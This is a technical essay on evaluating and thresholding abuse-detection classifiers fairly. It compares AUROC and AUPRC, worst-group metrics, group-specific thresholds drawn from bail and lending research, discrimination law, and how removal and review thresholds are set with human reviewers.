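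McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that the advice to prefer AUPRC over AUROC for imbalanced data is wrong. They found 424 publications that called AUPRC better for such data. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. A high AUROC may make a model look better than it is, but they point out that this doesn't matter when comparing models, because the comparison depends on which improvements raise the metric.

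Their first theorem writes both metrics in terms of the false positive rate. Pick a random abusive post, set the threshold t at its score, and measure the false positive rate there. Averaging over all abusive posts,

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − P(acceptable) × E[FPR(t) / P(score > t)].

The only difference that depends on the model is the division by P(score > t), the share of all posts scoring above the threshold. This share is tiny near the top of the ranking, so false positives there lower AUPRC far more than those further down.

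The second theorem concerns mistakes in which a model ranks an acceptable post directly above an abusive one. Swapping the two raises AUROC by the same amount wherever they are in the ranking, but raises AUPRC more when their scores are higher. Suppose a model ranks ten posts and the two abusive ones come second and eighth. Swapping the first and second posts raises AUROC by as much as swapping the seventh and eighth, but raises AUPRC more.

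| | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original ranking | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| After swapping first and second | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| After swapping seventh and eighth | 0.63 | 0.39 |

This matters for fairness because a group with little abuse usually has few high-scoring posts. The third theorem takes two groups and assumes that the scores are perfectly calibrated in the group with the lower base rate, b₀. As b₀ approaches zero,

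P(the swap that raises AUPRC most is between two posts from the other group) → 1.

If the base rates are far enough apart, a team selecting by AUPRC will therefore tend to choose improvements for the group with more abuse. The theorem gives no threshold for this gap, and it assumes perfect calibration, which no real classifier has.

### Evidence that AUPRC widens gaps

McDermott and colleagues first tested this on artificial data, with base rates of 5% in one group and 1% in the other. In one version, with 200 examples per group, they repeatedly corrected whichever mistake most improved the chosen metric. In a more realistic version, with 100 per group, they reshuffled the scores in 15 random ways at each step and kept the best result. They repeated each version on 20 datasets.

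Selecting by AUROC improved ranking in both groups together. When selection used AUPRC, ranking improved more in the group with the higher base rate, and in the reshuffling version the other group's AUROC fell. The samples were very small, though. A 1% base rate gives one positive example in 100, so results for the group with the lower base rate depended on one or two positive examples in each run.

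They trained decision-tree models on four real datasets about income, reoffending, law students and hospital patients. None of these were text datasets. For both sex and race, they checked whether models with a high overall AUPRC tended to favour the group with the higher base rate more than models with a high overall AUROC did. AUPRC had the predicted effect where the groups' base rates differed more, but there was no consistent pattern where they were close. Across the eight comparisons, the effect grew with the difference in base rates (rank correlation 0.905).

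The gaps in base rates were much smaller than the fivefold gap in the artificial data. Moderation may be closer to the artificial case, since hateful tweets were roughly ten times as common in HateDay's Indian sample as in its Kenyan one. The risk is plausible, but nobody has shown the effect in an abuse classifier.

### When only the top scores matter

The case for AUPRC is stronger when a platform acts only on the highest-scoring posts. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 posts are abusive. Model X ranks 990 acceptable posts at the top, then all the abusive ones, then everything else. Model Y ranks 900 abusive posts at the top and scatters the other 100 randomly among the rest.

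| | AUROC | AUPRC | Abusive posts among the top 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Model Y | 0.95 | 0.90 | 900 |

A platform that automatically removes the top 900 posts should choose Y, even though X has the higher AUROC. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) makes the general point that AUROC doesn't reflect the absolute number of errors.

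McDermott and colleagues partly agree. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are much worse than misses and fairness between groups isn't a concern, as when chemists choose molecules for expensive tests. They recommend AUROC when misses have serious consequences, when nobody knows how the model will be used, or when groups must share a scarce benefit fairly.

This advice doesn't fully cover automatic removal, where false positives are harmful and fairness matters too. A sensible compromise is to calculate AUPRC separately for each group and compare models within the group, so that a gain in A can't hide a loss in B. AUPRC depends on the base rate, so the figures for A and B shouldn't be compared with each other. Separate figures also can't show whether acceptable posts about one group score higher than abusive posts about another, which Borkan and colleagues' BPSN AUC measures. Once the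 team knows the threshold, the error rates at that threshold are more useful than any of these metrics.

### Selecting by the worst group

A team can also select the model with the highest worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group where it does worst. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models on 12 datasets, including CivilComments, a benchmark built from Borkan and colleagues' dataset of online comments. Each group in CivilComments combines an identity with a label, such as toxic comments that mention Muslims. Accuracy on a group of toxic comments is the recall for that identity, and accuracy on a group of harmless comments is the share the model leaves alone, so worst-group accuracy is the lowest of these figures across all identities.

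They then asked how much worst-group accuracy a team would lose by using a simpler metric to decide when to stop training, compared with choosing the best stopping point in hindsight.

| Metric used to choose | Points lost on CivilComments | Average over six datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 13.7 | 15.0 |
| AUROC | 8.2 | 8.4 |
| Balanced accuracy (the average of recall and one minus the false positive rate) | 3.5 | 2.7 |
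| Worst-class accuracy (the lower of those two figures) | 3.2 | 1.8 |

Worst-class accuracy needs no information about groups, so a platform that doesn't know its users' race or religion can still use it. The losses varied a lot between models, and the language models are several years old, but worst-class accuracy's advantage over overall accuracy is large.

A model with higher worst-group accuracy can have lower precision. On CivilComments, balancing the training data by group raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 73.3% but lowered precision on toxic comments from 57.8% to 50.2%. The published figures imply that recall rose from about 69% to 78% and the false positive rate from 11% to 17%. That is about three extra wrongful flags for each extra toxic comment caught, so the change is worthwhile only if c is above 3. About 18% of the comments in CivilComments were toxic. On a platform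 where 1% of posts are abusive, the same change in rates would cause about 67 extra wrongful flags for each extra catch.

Taking the minimum also makes the result depend on a single group, often a small one with noisy figures. A generalized mean is a compromise:

M = [(v₁ᵖ + ... + vₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p).

The generalised mean of the group scores equals the ordinary average when p = 1 and moves towards the minimum as p becomes more negative. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023) note in *Fair Enough* that a toxicity competition run by Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective API, used p = −5. If three groups score 0.95, 0.95 and 0.70, the average is 0.87, the minimum is 0.70 and the generalised mean with p = −5 is 0.81.

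All of these methods except worst-class accuracy require a list of groups. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) proposes measuring performance on the worst subpopulation above a chosen size, such as 10% of the data. This could catch poor results for people who belong to several minorities at once, whom a fixed list often omits. But the worst 10% might be a mixture of unrelated hard posts, so someone would still have to read them to find out whom the errors affect.

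### Accuracy parity and trade-off curves

A team can plot performance and fairness against each other instead of combining them into one number. Suppose three models have total daily costs of 2,500, 2,600 and 2,700, and gaps in false positive rates between groups of 1.5, 0.4 and 0.6 percentage points. The team can discard the model that costs 2,700, because the one that costs 2,600 is better on both measures. The other two form the Pareto front, the set of models that no other model beats on both measures. To choose between them, the team must judge whether reducing the gap by 1.1 percentage points is worth an extra 100 a day.

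Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech*, trained classifiers to produce such a curve. Their fairness goal was accuracy parity, meaning equal accuracy in two groups. Accuracy can't guide training directly, because a tiny change to a model usually changes none of its decisions. They used cross-entropy instead, a penalty that grows smoothly as the score moves away from the correct label, and weighted it to offset the imbalance between toxic and harmless posts. With L₁ and L₀ as the average penalties in the two groups,

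GAP loss = (L₁ − L₀)².

Training then minimizes α × (overall penalty) + (1 − α) × (GAP loss). Teams normally retrain the model for each value of α. Gupta and colleagues instead trained a second network to generate the classifier's parameters for any α, which cut the time for five settings from about 500 minutes to 260. This lets people see the actual trade-offs before choosing one.

They tested the method on the 24,783 tweets that Sap and colleagues had studied, grouped by the author's inferred dialect, and on CivilComments, grouped by whether a comment was about men or women.

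| α | Tweets: accuracy gap (points) | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: F1 | Comments: accuracy gap (points) | Comments: accuracy | Comments: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (accuracy only) | 5.9 | 88.9% | 0.71 | 3.9 | 84.7% | 0.65 |
| 0.75 | 4.2 | 88.5% | 0.70 | 3.3 | 84.6% | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 88.1% | 0.69 | 2.6 | 84.5% | 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 87.7% | 0.67 | 1.5 | 84.5% | 0.60 |
| 0 (fairness only) | 0.1 | 87.3% | 0.66 | 0.3 | 84.4% | 0.58 |

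With parity, accuracy on the comments fell by only 0.3 points, but F1 fell from 0.65 to 0.58. A team that selected models by F1 might therefore have rejected the fairer one.

The result on tweets is harder to call an improvement. Annotators had labelled 97% of the tweets in African American English as toxic, so a classifier that flagged all of them would be 97% accurate for that group. Training for parity raised the group's accuracy from 84.5% to 87.3%. With so few tweets labelled harmless, the model almost certainly did this by flagging more of the group's tweets, many of which annotators may have mislabelled. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge the risk of biased labels and say they only balance accuracy on the data as annotated. They didn't report recall or false positive rates by group, which would have shown whose errors increased as the gap narrowed.

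Accuracy parity has a more basic weakness for moderation, because it treats both kinds of error as interchangeable. Two groups can have equal accuracy while one suffers mostly wrongful removals and the other mostly missed abuse. The follow-up paper, *Fairly Accurate* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2025), recommends accuracy parity for a different task, detecting which groups a post is about, where it treats both errors as equally harmful. Across seven racial groups, its method cut the largest gap in balanced accuracy from 21.9 points to 5.5. Balanced accuracy rose from 65% to 79% for posts about Native Americans and fell from 87% to 84% for posts about Black people.

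The same paper examines whether accuracy parity is compatible with equalized odds. With b as the base rate,

accuracy = b × recall + (1 − b) × (1 − false positive rate).

Equalized odds requires two groups to have the same recall and false positive rate. If their base rates differ, their accuracy also differs unless recall equals one minus the false positive rate. For example, a classifier with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% is 80% accurate at any base rate. *Fairly Accurate* lists only two exceptions, equal base rates and random prediction. The second is too narrow, because the classifier in this example is far from random.

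A team with a trade-off curve still has to pick a point on it, and the selection rule can determine which method looks best. Han and colleagues compared four ways of reducing bias in a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies. They applied seven selection rules, such as the highest accuracy, or the greatest fairness within five points of the original accuracy. Each method was best under at least one rule.

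One of those rules picks the model closest to perfect accuracy and perfect fairness:

distance = √[(1 − accuracy)² + (1 − fairness)²].

This gives accuracy and fairness equal weight, which Han and colleagues acknowledge may not match what users want. A platform can express its priorities more directly with a constraint. For example, it can choose the model with the lowest FP + c · FN among those that keep every group's false positive rate below 1%. It should fix c and the limit before seeing the results, so that nobody can set them to favour a particular model.

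## One threshold for everyone or one for each group

The formula 1/(1 + c) gives a platform the same threshold for every group, but error rates will usually still differ between groups. The platform can close those gaps by giving each group its own threshold. Researchers have argued since at least 2016 about whether it should. Much of the early argument was about bail, where a court decides whether to detain a defendant before trial.

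### Why a single threshold costs least

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, start from a simple account of what a court gains and loses by detaining people. Preventing a violent crime counts as 1, and detaining anyone costs k, a number between 0 and 1. If p is a defendant's probability of committing a violent crime when released, and d is 1 for detention and 0 for release, the value of a policy is

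utility = E[d × (p − k)].

Detaining someone adds to the total when their risk p is above k and subtracts from it when p is below k. The best policy therefore detains everyone whose risk exceeds k and nobody else, whatever their race. In content moderation, k is the threshold 1/(1 + c).

A court that also wants to detain each group at the same rate has to depart from this policy. If it must detain 30% of each group, the best it can do is detain the riskiest 30% of each, and the risk cutoff will usually differ between groups.

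Requiring equal false positive rates also leads to a threshold for each group, but the proof takes more work. Suppose a court detains 100 people with a 20% risk of committing a violent crime and releases 200 people from the same group with a 60% risk. Reversing those decisions frees 80 people who would not commit a violent crime and detains 80 others who would not, so the group's false positive rate stays the same. But the number of people detained who would commit a violent crime rises from 20 to 120. A swap like this can improve any policy that doesn't follow a threshold within each group, so the best policy must follow one.

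The thresholds for the groups would coincide only by luck, even if the groups had equal base rates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe two populations with the same average risk, one of which has more high-risk people. Applying a single threshold means detaining more of that population, including more of its harmless members. The conflict can therefore persist when base rates are equal and the impossibility results no longer apply.

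### What equal rates cost in Broward County

The team estimated the size of the trade-off using records of 3,377 Black and white defendants from Broward County, Florida. They trained their own model, which did not use race, to predict an arrest for violent crime within two years. They then compared policies that each detained 30% of defendants.

| Policy | Low-risk people among those detained | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
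|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 10% | 4% |

If the court equalized false positive rates across groups for all 3,377 defendants, it would detain about 1,000 people. About 140 of them would be "low-risk", meaning that a single threshold would have released them and detained riskier people instead.

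Another drawback of the single threshold was that it detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who had no later arrest for a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues don't say which policy a court should choose. Their utility function leaves out long-term effects and treats all violent crimes as equally bad, and arrests are an imperfect record of crime. The 7% figure also applies only to this model and detention rate.

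They also list ways to reduce the harm while keeping a single threshold. A court could collect better data, raise the threshold for everyone, or replace detention with supervision so that each mistake does less harm. A platform could similarly label more posts, raise its threshold, or use warnings instead of removals.

### Calibrated scores that discriminate

A single threshold can still be unfair if the scores use less information about one group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. In both groups, 20% of defendants reoffend, and the official applies a 30% threshold to everyone. He uses prior arrests to give Black defendants risk scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores the same information for white defendants and scores them all at 20%. The scores are calibrated in both groups, but he detains only the Black defendants scored at 40%.

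They found no evidence that anyone had built scores this way on purpose, but they note that negligence can have similar effects. On a platform, this could happen in any language the classifier handles poorly. If the classifier can't distinguish abusive posts from acceptable ones, calibrated scores will all be close to the base rate, and a threshold of 50% will remove nothing. Authors in that language will never have an acceptable post removed, but people attacked in that language will have no protection. A calibration check wouldn't detect this, so the platform should also check recall in each language.

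### The case for equal error rates

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro argue that requiring equal error rates moves the "burden of uncertainty" from the group a classifier judges less accurately to the company, which can improve the classifier. Under a single threshold, people in that group are harmed by the classifier's mistakes, and the company may have little reason to improve it for them if the group is small. If the company has to equalize error rates, it loses money until it improves the classifier.

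"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" tested several rules for setting lending thresholds on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. It assumed a hypothetical lender that makes money on borrowers with at least an 82% chance of avoiding default. With one threshold for everyone, among applicants who would have repaid, Black applicants were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian applicants.

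| Rule | Share of maximum profit kept |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal approval rates among people who would repay | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds (equal approval rates among people who would repay and among people who would default) | 80.2% |
| Equal approval rates overall | 69.8% |

Equalized odds requires a pair of error rates that the lender can achieve in every group, so its predictions can be no more accurate for anyone than they are for the group it predicts worst. One threshold per group may not be enough to equalize both error rates. The lender may need two thresholds for a group, approving everyone above the higher one and a random share of the people between them.

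On a platform, that would mean deciding some removals at random, which would be hard to explain to someone whose post was removed. It would also mean moderating English as badly as the language the platform handles worst. Equalizing recall alone avoids the randomness and lets the platform keep some of its better accuracy in English.

The argument about incentives is also weaker for moderation than for lending. A lender loses its own money when it approves the wrong people, but if a platform makes its English moderation worse to match its Amharic moderation, it mostly harms English-speaking authors and the people they attack. The platform itself is harmed only if users leave or complain, or if regulators or advertisers object.

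Hardt and colleagues recommend adjusting thresholds only when the data and features can't be improved further. They also prove that the cause of a gap can't be determined from error rates. They construct two situations with identical scores, outcomes and group memberships. In one, the score uses race or a stand-in for it, such as the language spoken at home. In the other, it uses something that directly affects loan repayment, such as wealth. A moderation team has the same problem when one group has more false positives. The classifier may treat the group's dialect as a sign of abuse, or the group may write more borderline posts, and someone has to read the posts to find out which.

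### Equal costs and equal thresholds

Bakalar and colleagues at Facebook reject equal error rates as a default. They return to the example of the doctor who considers an untreated cancer four times as bad as unnecessary chemotherapy and so treats anyone with a risk above 20%. In this version, the doctor has both female and male patients.

| Chance of cancer | 1 in 10 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 2 | Cancers left untreated |
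|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women (number with cancer) | 10 (1) | 6 (1) | 8 (2) | 10 (5) | 2 of 9, or 22% |
| Men (number with cancer) | 10 (1) | 12 (2) | 4 (1) | 6 (3) | 3 of 7, or 43% |

The men's false negative rate is nearly twice the women's because more of the men's cancers are in low-risk patients. The doctor could almost close the gap by no longer treating women with a 1 in 4 risk, which would raise the women's rate to 44%. This would raise the cost for those eight women from 6 to 8 without helping any of the men. Treating men with a 1 in 6 risk would lower the men's rate to 14% but raise the cost for those men from 8 to 10.

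Bakalar and colleagues conclude from this that the platform should apply the same implied threshold to every group if the harm from a wrongful removal doesn't depend on which group it affects, and neither does the harm from a missed post.

Different thresholds are justified when the same error does more harm to one group than to another. If the cancer were more aggressive in women, the doctor should start treating women at a lower estimated risk, even though this would widen the gap in false negative rates. If a platform's missing an attack on one group does twice as much harm as missing an attack on others, c might be 8 for that group instead of 4. The threshold for posts attacking that group would then fall from 20% to 11%.

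They make two further objections to equal error rates in moderation. One is that these rates depend on posts that no system would remove. For example, two groups might each write 1,000 borderline but acceptable posts, and the platform might wrongly remove 100 from each. If one group also posts 9,000 birthday greetings and the other 99,000, their false positive rates are 1% and 0.1%, even though the platform treated their borderline posts identically.

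The other objection is that abusers could exploit the rule. If a group writes 100 abusive posts and the platform misses 40, the group's false negative rate is 40%. Abusers in the group could then lower the rate to 20% by adding 100 blatant posts that the system is sure to catch. To bring it back to 40%, the platform would have to miss 80 of the original 100 posts.

These are good reasons not to set thresholds by error rates, but they don't show that equal implied thresholds are fair to everyone. The principle only minimizes the total cost of errors, and in moderation the two kinds of error harm different people. Authors whose acceptable posts are removed have more reason to object if most of them come from one group.

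### Thresholds that spare the worst posts

A platform may want to narrow a gap between groups without closing it. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, work out the best rules for doing this. Of all possible ways to turn data into yes-or-no decisions, they keep those on the Pareto front for fairness and usefulness to the decision maker. For a wide range of fairness measures, they prove that every rule on the front applies a threshold to each group's probabilities. The result covers partial fairness and goals other than equality, such as helping the worst-off group, but not equalized odds, which compares two rates at once.

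For equal removal rates, the thresholds have a simple form. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, use a formula from earlier work that gives the most accurate classifier for a permitted gap in removal rates. Rewritten as probabilities, the thresholds are

½ + s / (2q₁) for group 1 and ½ − s / (2q₀) for group 0,

where q₁ and q₀ are the groups' shares of all posts, and s is a number that the team increases until the gap is small enough. If group 1 writes 10% of the posts and s is 0.02, its threshold is 60% and the other group's is 49%. The smaller group's threshold moves further because each post left up has a larger effect on its removal rate. A team can change s without retraining the classifier.

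Some of Wilms and Heitz's thresholds, however, work in the opposite direction. Under certain fairness measures, such as equal precision, the best rule may act on the less likely cases and spare the more likely ones. For example, a platform might have two queues of reported posts and normally remove any post with more than a 40% chance of being abusive.

| Chance of being abusive | Posts from group 1 | Posts from group 2 |
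|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 0 |
| 70% | 100 | 0 |
| 60% | 0 | 100 |
| 50% | 100 | 0 |
| 5% | 0 | 200 |

With the 40% threshold, precision is 70% for group 1 and 60% for group 2. The platform can't raise group 2's precision, because none of its posts has more than a 60% chance of being abusive. Raising group 1's threshold would widen the gap. The platform can therefore best equalize precision by removing group 1's posts with a 70% or 50% chance of being abusive and leaving up its 100 posts most likely to be abusive.

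This happens because 70% of group 1's reported posts are abusive, which is above the required precision of 60%. It is unlikely across a whole platform where 2% of posts are abusive, but it could happen in a queue that is mostly abuse.

Another measure that can have this effect covers only positive decisions, such as giving a patient a treatment. It counts each correct one as a gain for the group and each wrong one as an equal loss. In an artificial example, Wilms and Heitz found that once the permitted gap between the groups on this measure fell below 0.18, the best rules favoured the less likely cases in one group. A team that uses software to optimize a fairness measure should therefore read some of the posts that the resulting rule leaves up.

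Group thresholds can also appear without anyone setting them. Wilms and Heitz examined an income classifier that was trained to reduce a gap between groups without access to group membership. It treated the two groups about the same when tuned for accuracy alone, but when it was tuned to reduce the gap to five percentage points, it applied a different, somewhat blurred threshold to each group, because group membership could be inferred from other information about people. This result comes from one dataset, but the same could easily happen with text, since a classifier trained to close a gap between dialects can often recognize the dialect from the words.

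### What carries over from bail to posts

The argument for a single threshold depends only on probabilities and the harm each kind of error does, so it works for posts as well as for defendants, and in one respect it is easier to apply to posts. The Broward comparison held the number of detainees fixed, so releasing one person meant detaining another. A platform has no quota of removals, so, as Bakalar and colleagues point out, it can be more lenient with one group's authors without being stricter with another's. The trade-off is between authors and the people who see or suffer the abuse.

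The people targeted by abusive posts may belong to the same group as the authors. If most of the abuse written by members of group A targets other members of A, a more lenient threshold for A's authors gives A's members less protection. A platform that intends to help a group by raising its authors' threshold should first check whom their abusive posts target.

The labels also differ, because the bail model predicted arrests, which are events, while a label on a post is someone's judgement of whether it breaks a policy. If annotators misread a dialect, thresholds that look equal across groups may differ. For example, if half of the dialect posts at the threshold are really abusive and annotators wrongly mark a fifth of the acceptable ones as abusive, the measured implied threshold is 60% when the true one is 50%. Moderation does have the advantage that reviewers can still check a removed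 post, whereas nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

The correct label for a post containing a slur may depend on who wrote it. Chance and colleagues asked members of three communities whether they would report posts containing slurs, first assuming the author belonged to their community and then assuming the author did not. For two of the three slurs, Perspective API's scores were closer to their answers about outsiders than to their answers about members. A system that knew the author's group could use it as evidence of whether the post broke the rule, without holding the group to a different standard. In the Broward data, by contrast, adding race to the model didn't improve its predictions.

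Platforms usually don't know the author's group, though. Bakalar and colleagues say that platforms may ask for age and gender but rarely collect race, religion or sexual orientation, and that they sometimes lacked the data to check for unfairness. If a platform guesses the group from dialect and sets the threshold accordingly, abusers can imitate a dialect to get a more lenient threshold, an option defendants don't have when thresholds depend on race.

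### Correcting scores or favouring a group

"The same threshold" can mean the same score or the same probability of abuse, and these differ when groups have different base rates. Suppose a classifier uses the same score threshold in communities A and B, with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate in both. If 2% of posts in A and 0.5% of posts in B are abusive, about 62% of flagged posts in A are abusive, compared with 29% in B.

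Bakalar and colleagues' method for human reviewers gives a way to estimate the implied thresholds. It assumes that acceptable and abusive posts follow two bell curves of equal width. With b as the base rate and Φ⁻¹ as the function that turns a share of a standard bell curve into a position on it,

t = Φ⁻¹(1 − false positive rate)

d = t − Φ⁻¹(1 − recall)

c = [(1 − b) / b] × exp(d²/2 − t·d).

This gives a c of 4.7 in A and 19 in B, or implied thresholds of 18% and 5%. The platform is removing posts in B on much weaker evidence than in A, although the score threshold and both error rates are the same in both groups. It can correct this by raising B's score threshold until the implied threshold there is also 18%.

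| B, per day | Same score threshold as A | Same implied threshold as A |
|---|---|---|
| Implied threshold | 5% | 18% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.28% |
| Recall | 80% | 66% |
| Wrongful removals | 995 | 280 |
| Missed abuse | 100 | 172 |

When c is 4.7, the correction cuts the total cost in B by about a quarter. It also makes the error rates unequal and leaves 72 more abusive posts up each day, so the people attacked in those posts have reason to ask why A's ratio is right.

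B now has its own score threshold, but this doesn't favour B's authors, because the platform requires the same probability of abuse in both communities. Raising B's implied threshold to 30% would favour them, and the platform would need a reason, such as evidence that wrongful removals do more harm in B. The same test applies to a dialect. If only 43% of dialect posts scored at 0.7 are abusive, lowering their score to 0.43 corrects an error in the scores and doesn't favour people who write in the dialect.

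To apply this test, a platform has to estimate the probability of abuse at the threshold in each group. Few posts score exactly at the threshold, so it has to use posts on either side, and a simple average would mislead because lower scores are more common. If 300 posts just below the threshold are abusive 70% of the time and 100 just above it are abusive 90% of the time, the average is 75%, although the probability at the threshold is probably close to 80%. Bakalar and colleagues instead fit a straight line,

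label = β₀ + β₁ × (score − threshold),

to posts near the threshold, giving more weight to the closest ones. The label is 1 for abusive posts and 0 for others, so β₀ estimates the implied threshold. A clear difference in β₀ between groups means that the platform is holding them to different standards.

Direct measurements of calibration by dialect are hard to find. Sap and colleagues reported high false positive rates on African American English. These rates are consistent with miscalibration but don't prove it, because calibrated scores can also produce unequal error rates.

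The evidence is better for groups that posts mention. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained a small language model on online comments and measured the average gap between its scores and the actual share of toxic comments. The gap was 0.013 overall but ranged from 0.039 for comments mentioning women to 0.144 for those mentioning Jewish people. The true differences are probably smaller, because this measure makes even a calibrated classifier look miscalibrated on small samples, and each group had only 83 to 566 test comments.

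Surana then tried setting a threshold for each group to bring its error rate closer to that of comments mentioning no group, but this hardly helped. The gap for comments mentioning white people fell from 19.9 percentage points to 19.7, and the gap for comments mentioning Muslims rose from 9.3 to 11.2. One likely reason is that the classifier ranked comments poorly within some groups. AUROC was 0.76 among comments mentioning white people, compared with 0.94 overall. A new threshold can compensate for scores that are too high or too low, but it can't separate toxic comments from harmless ones with the same scores.

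Retraining can also undo a correction. When Surana gave rarer groups more weight in training, harmless comments about them ranked lower relative to toxic comments about other subjects, as intended. But calibration error for comments mentioning white people, which had been 0.077 higher than for comments mentioning no group, became 0.232 higher. A team that retrains its classifier should therefore re-estimate each group's implied threshold.

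### What discrimination law says

Corbett-Davies and colleagues wrote in 2017 that separate thresholds by race would probably trigger strict scrutiny, the most demanding test that US courts apply under the Equal Protection Clause. They worried that a court might release a Black defendant while detaining a white defendant with the same risk, and they considered this a point in favour of a single threshold. The clause restrains public bodies, so it doesn't directly settle what a private platform may do.

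Many legal systems distinguish direct discrimination, which treats people differently because of their group, from indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage. Setting a threshold for each group risks direct discrimination, while a single threshold risks indirect discrimination if its results are very unequal. Wilms and Heitz note that a court may also ask whether the decision maker could have met its goals with less inequality. Their Pareto front could help answer that, since it shows how much a gap could shrink at a given level of performance. But the rules on the front use group thresholds, so the law might forbid them.

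They leave open how the law should treat a classifier that learns group thresholds without being given anyone's group. If explicit group thresholds are discriminatory, it is unclear why the same decisions should be lawful when a model reaches them indirectly.

Correcting miscalibration may also carry legal risk. The correction holds everyone to the same standard of evidence, but a platform that corrects scores by race still has to classify people by race. Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention that using race even as an input to a risk model raises legal complications. Correcting scores by language, or setting thresholds by the severity of an attack, avoids recording anyone's race, although language can be a close proxy for ethnicity.

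## Setting removal and review thresholds in a moderation system

With a single threshold, a platform can only remove a post or leave it up. Most large platforms can also send a post to a human reviewer or show it to fewer people. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes a common design with two thresholds. The system removes posts that score above the higher threshold, leaves up those that score below the lower one and sends the rest to reviewers.

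### A threshold for each action

These thresholds also follow from the costs of errors. As before, removing a post has an expected cost of 1 − p and leaving it up has one of c × p, where p is the probability that it is abusive. A review takes up a reviewer's time, which costs r on the same scale. If reviewers never make mistakes, a platform should review a post when r is smaller than both of the other costs, which means when

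r / c < p < 1 − r.

Suppose wrongly removing a post and wrongly leaving one up are equally bad, and reviewing a post is a tenth as bad as either error. The platform should then leave up posts with less than a 10% probability of breaking its rules, review those between 10% and 90%, and remove those above 90%. Without reviewers, it would remove everything above 50%.

Showing a post less widely does part of the good of removing it and part of the harm. Suppose it prevents a share e of the harm from an abusive post, and does a share h of the harm that removal would do to the author of an acceptable one. Without reviewers, it is the cheapest option when

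h / (h + c·e) < p < (1 − h) / [(1 − h) + c·(1 − e)].

If c is 1, e is 0.5 and h is 0.2, that range runs from 29% to 62%. If h equals e, both ends are 1/(1 + c) and the range disappears. Reducing a post's reach is therefore worthwhile only if the share of abuse's harm it prevents (e) is larger than the share of removal's harm it does to acceptable posts (h). That condition may not hold for people who post to reach strangers. In two cases from the Israel-Hamas war, the Oversight Board found that Meta had kept posts out of recommendations even though Meta had decided the posts were meant to raise awareness.

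In this example, reduced reach costs at least 0.29 per post whenever it costs less than both removal and leaving the post up, while a review costs 0.1. Reduced reach therefore makes most sense for posts that are still waiting for a reviewer.

A harsher penalty needs a higher threshold. If a strike against the account makes a mistaken removal three times as harmful, the threshold for removal without review rises from 50% to 75%.

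### Removing and reviewing posts in A and B

Suppose a calibrated classifier sorts a day's posts in communities A and B into four bands.

| Probability of abuse | Posts in A | Abusive posts in A | Posts in B | Abusive posts in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 800 | 760 | 100 | 95 |
| 60% | 1,000 | 600 | 200 | 120 |
| 20% | 1,500 | 300 | 600 | 120 |
| Below 1% | 96,700 | 340 | 99,100 | 165 |

The next table compares four policies, assuming for now that reviewers are always right.

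| Policy | Recall in A | Recall in B | Wrongful removals in A | Wrongful removals in B | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the 95% band | 38% | 19% | 40 | 5 | 0 |
| Remove the 95% and 60% bands | 68% | 43% | 440 | 85 | 0 |
| Remove the 95% band, review the 60% band | 68% | 43% | 40 | 5 | 1,200 |
| Remove the 95% band, review the 60% and 20% bands | 83% | 67% | 40 | 5 | 3,300 |

Under the first policy, precision is 95% in both communities, so a platform that checked only precision would miss that an abusive post in B is half as likely to be removed. This gap arises even though the scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same, because the classifier gives high scores to a much smaller share of B's abusive posts.

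Reviewers narrow this gap, so having too few reduces recall more in group B than in group A. If the platform can complete only 1,200 reviews instead of 3,300 and uses them on the 60% band, recall falls by 15 percentage points in A and 24 in B.

### When reviewers make mistakes

Suppose reviewers remove 90% of the abusive posts they see and 5% of the acceptable ones. With 3,300 reviews, recall falls from 83% to about 79% in A and from 67% to 62% in B. Wrongful removals rise from 40 to 120 in A and from 5 to 33 in B.

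If reviewers misread B's dialect and remove 20% of the acceptable posts they see from B, wrongful removals in B rise to 117, more than the 85 that would result from removing the top two bands without review. Comparing false positive rates would not reveal the problem, because the rate is 0.12% in both communities. Reviewers are four times as likely to misjudge an acceptable post from B, but they see only about a third as many acceptable posts from B as from the other community. The platform therefore needs to measure reviewers' error rates on the posts they review, separately for each group.

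Reviewers' mistakes also change which posts are worth reviewing. If they remove a share s of abusive posts and a share f of acceptable ones, the lower threshold for review becomes

(r + f) / (c·s + f).

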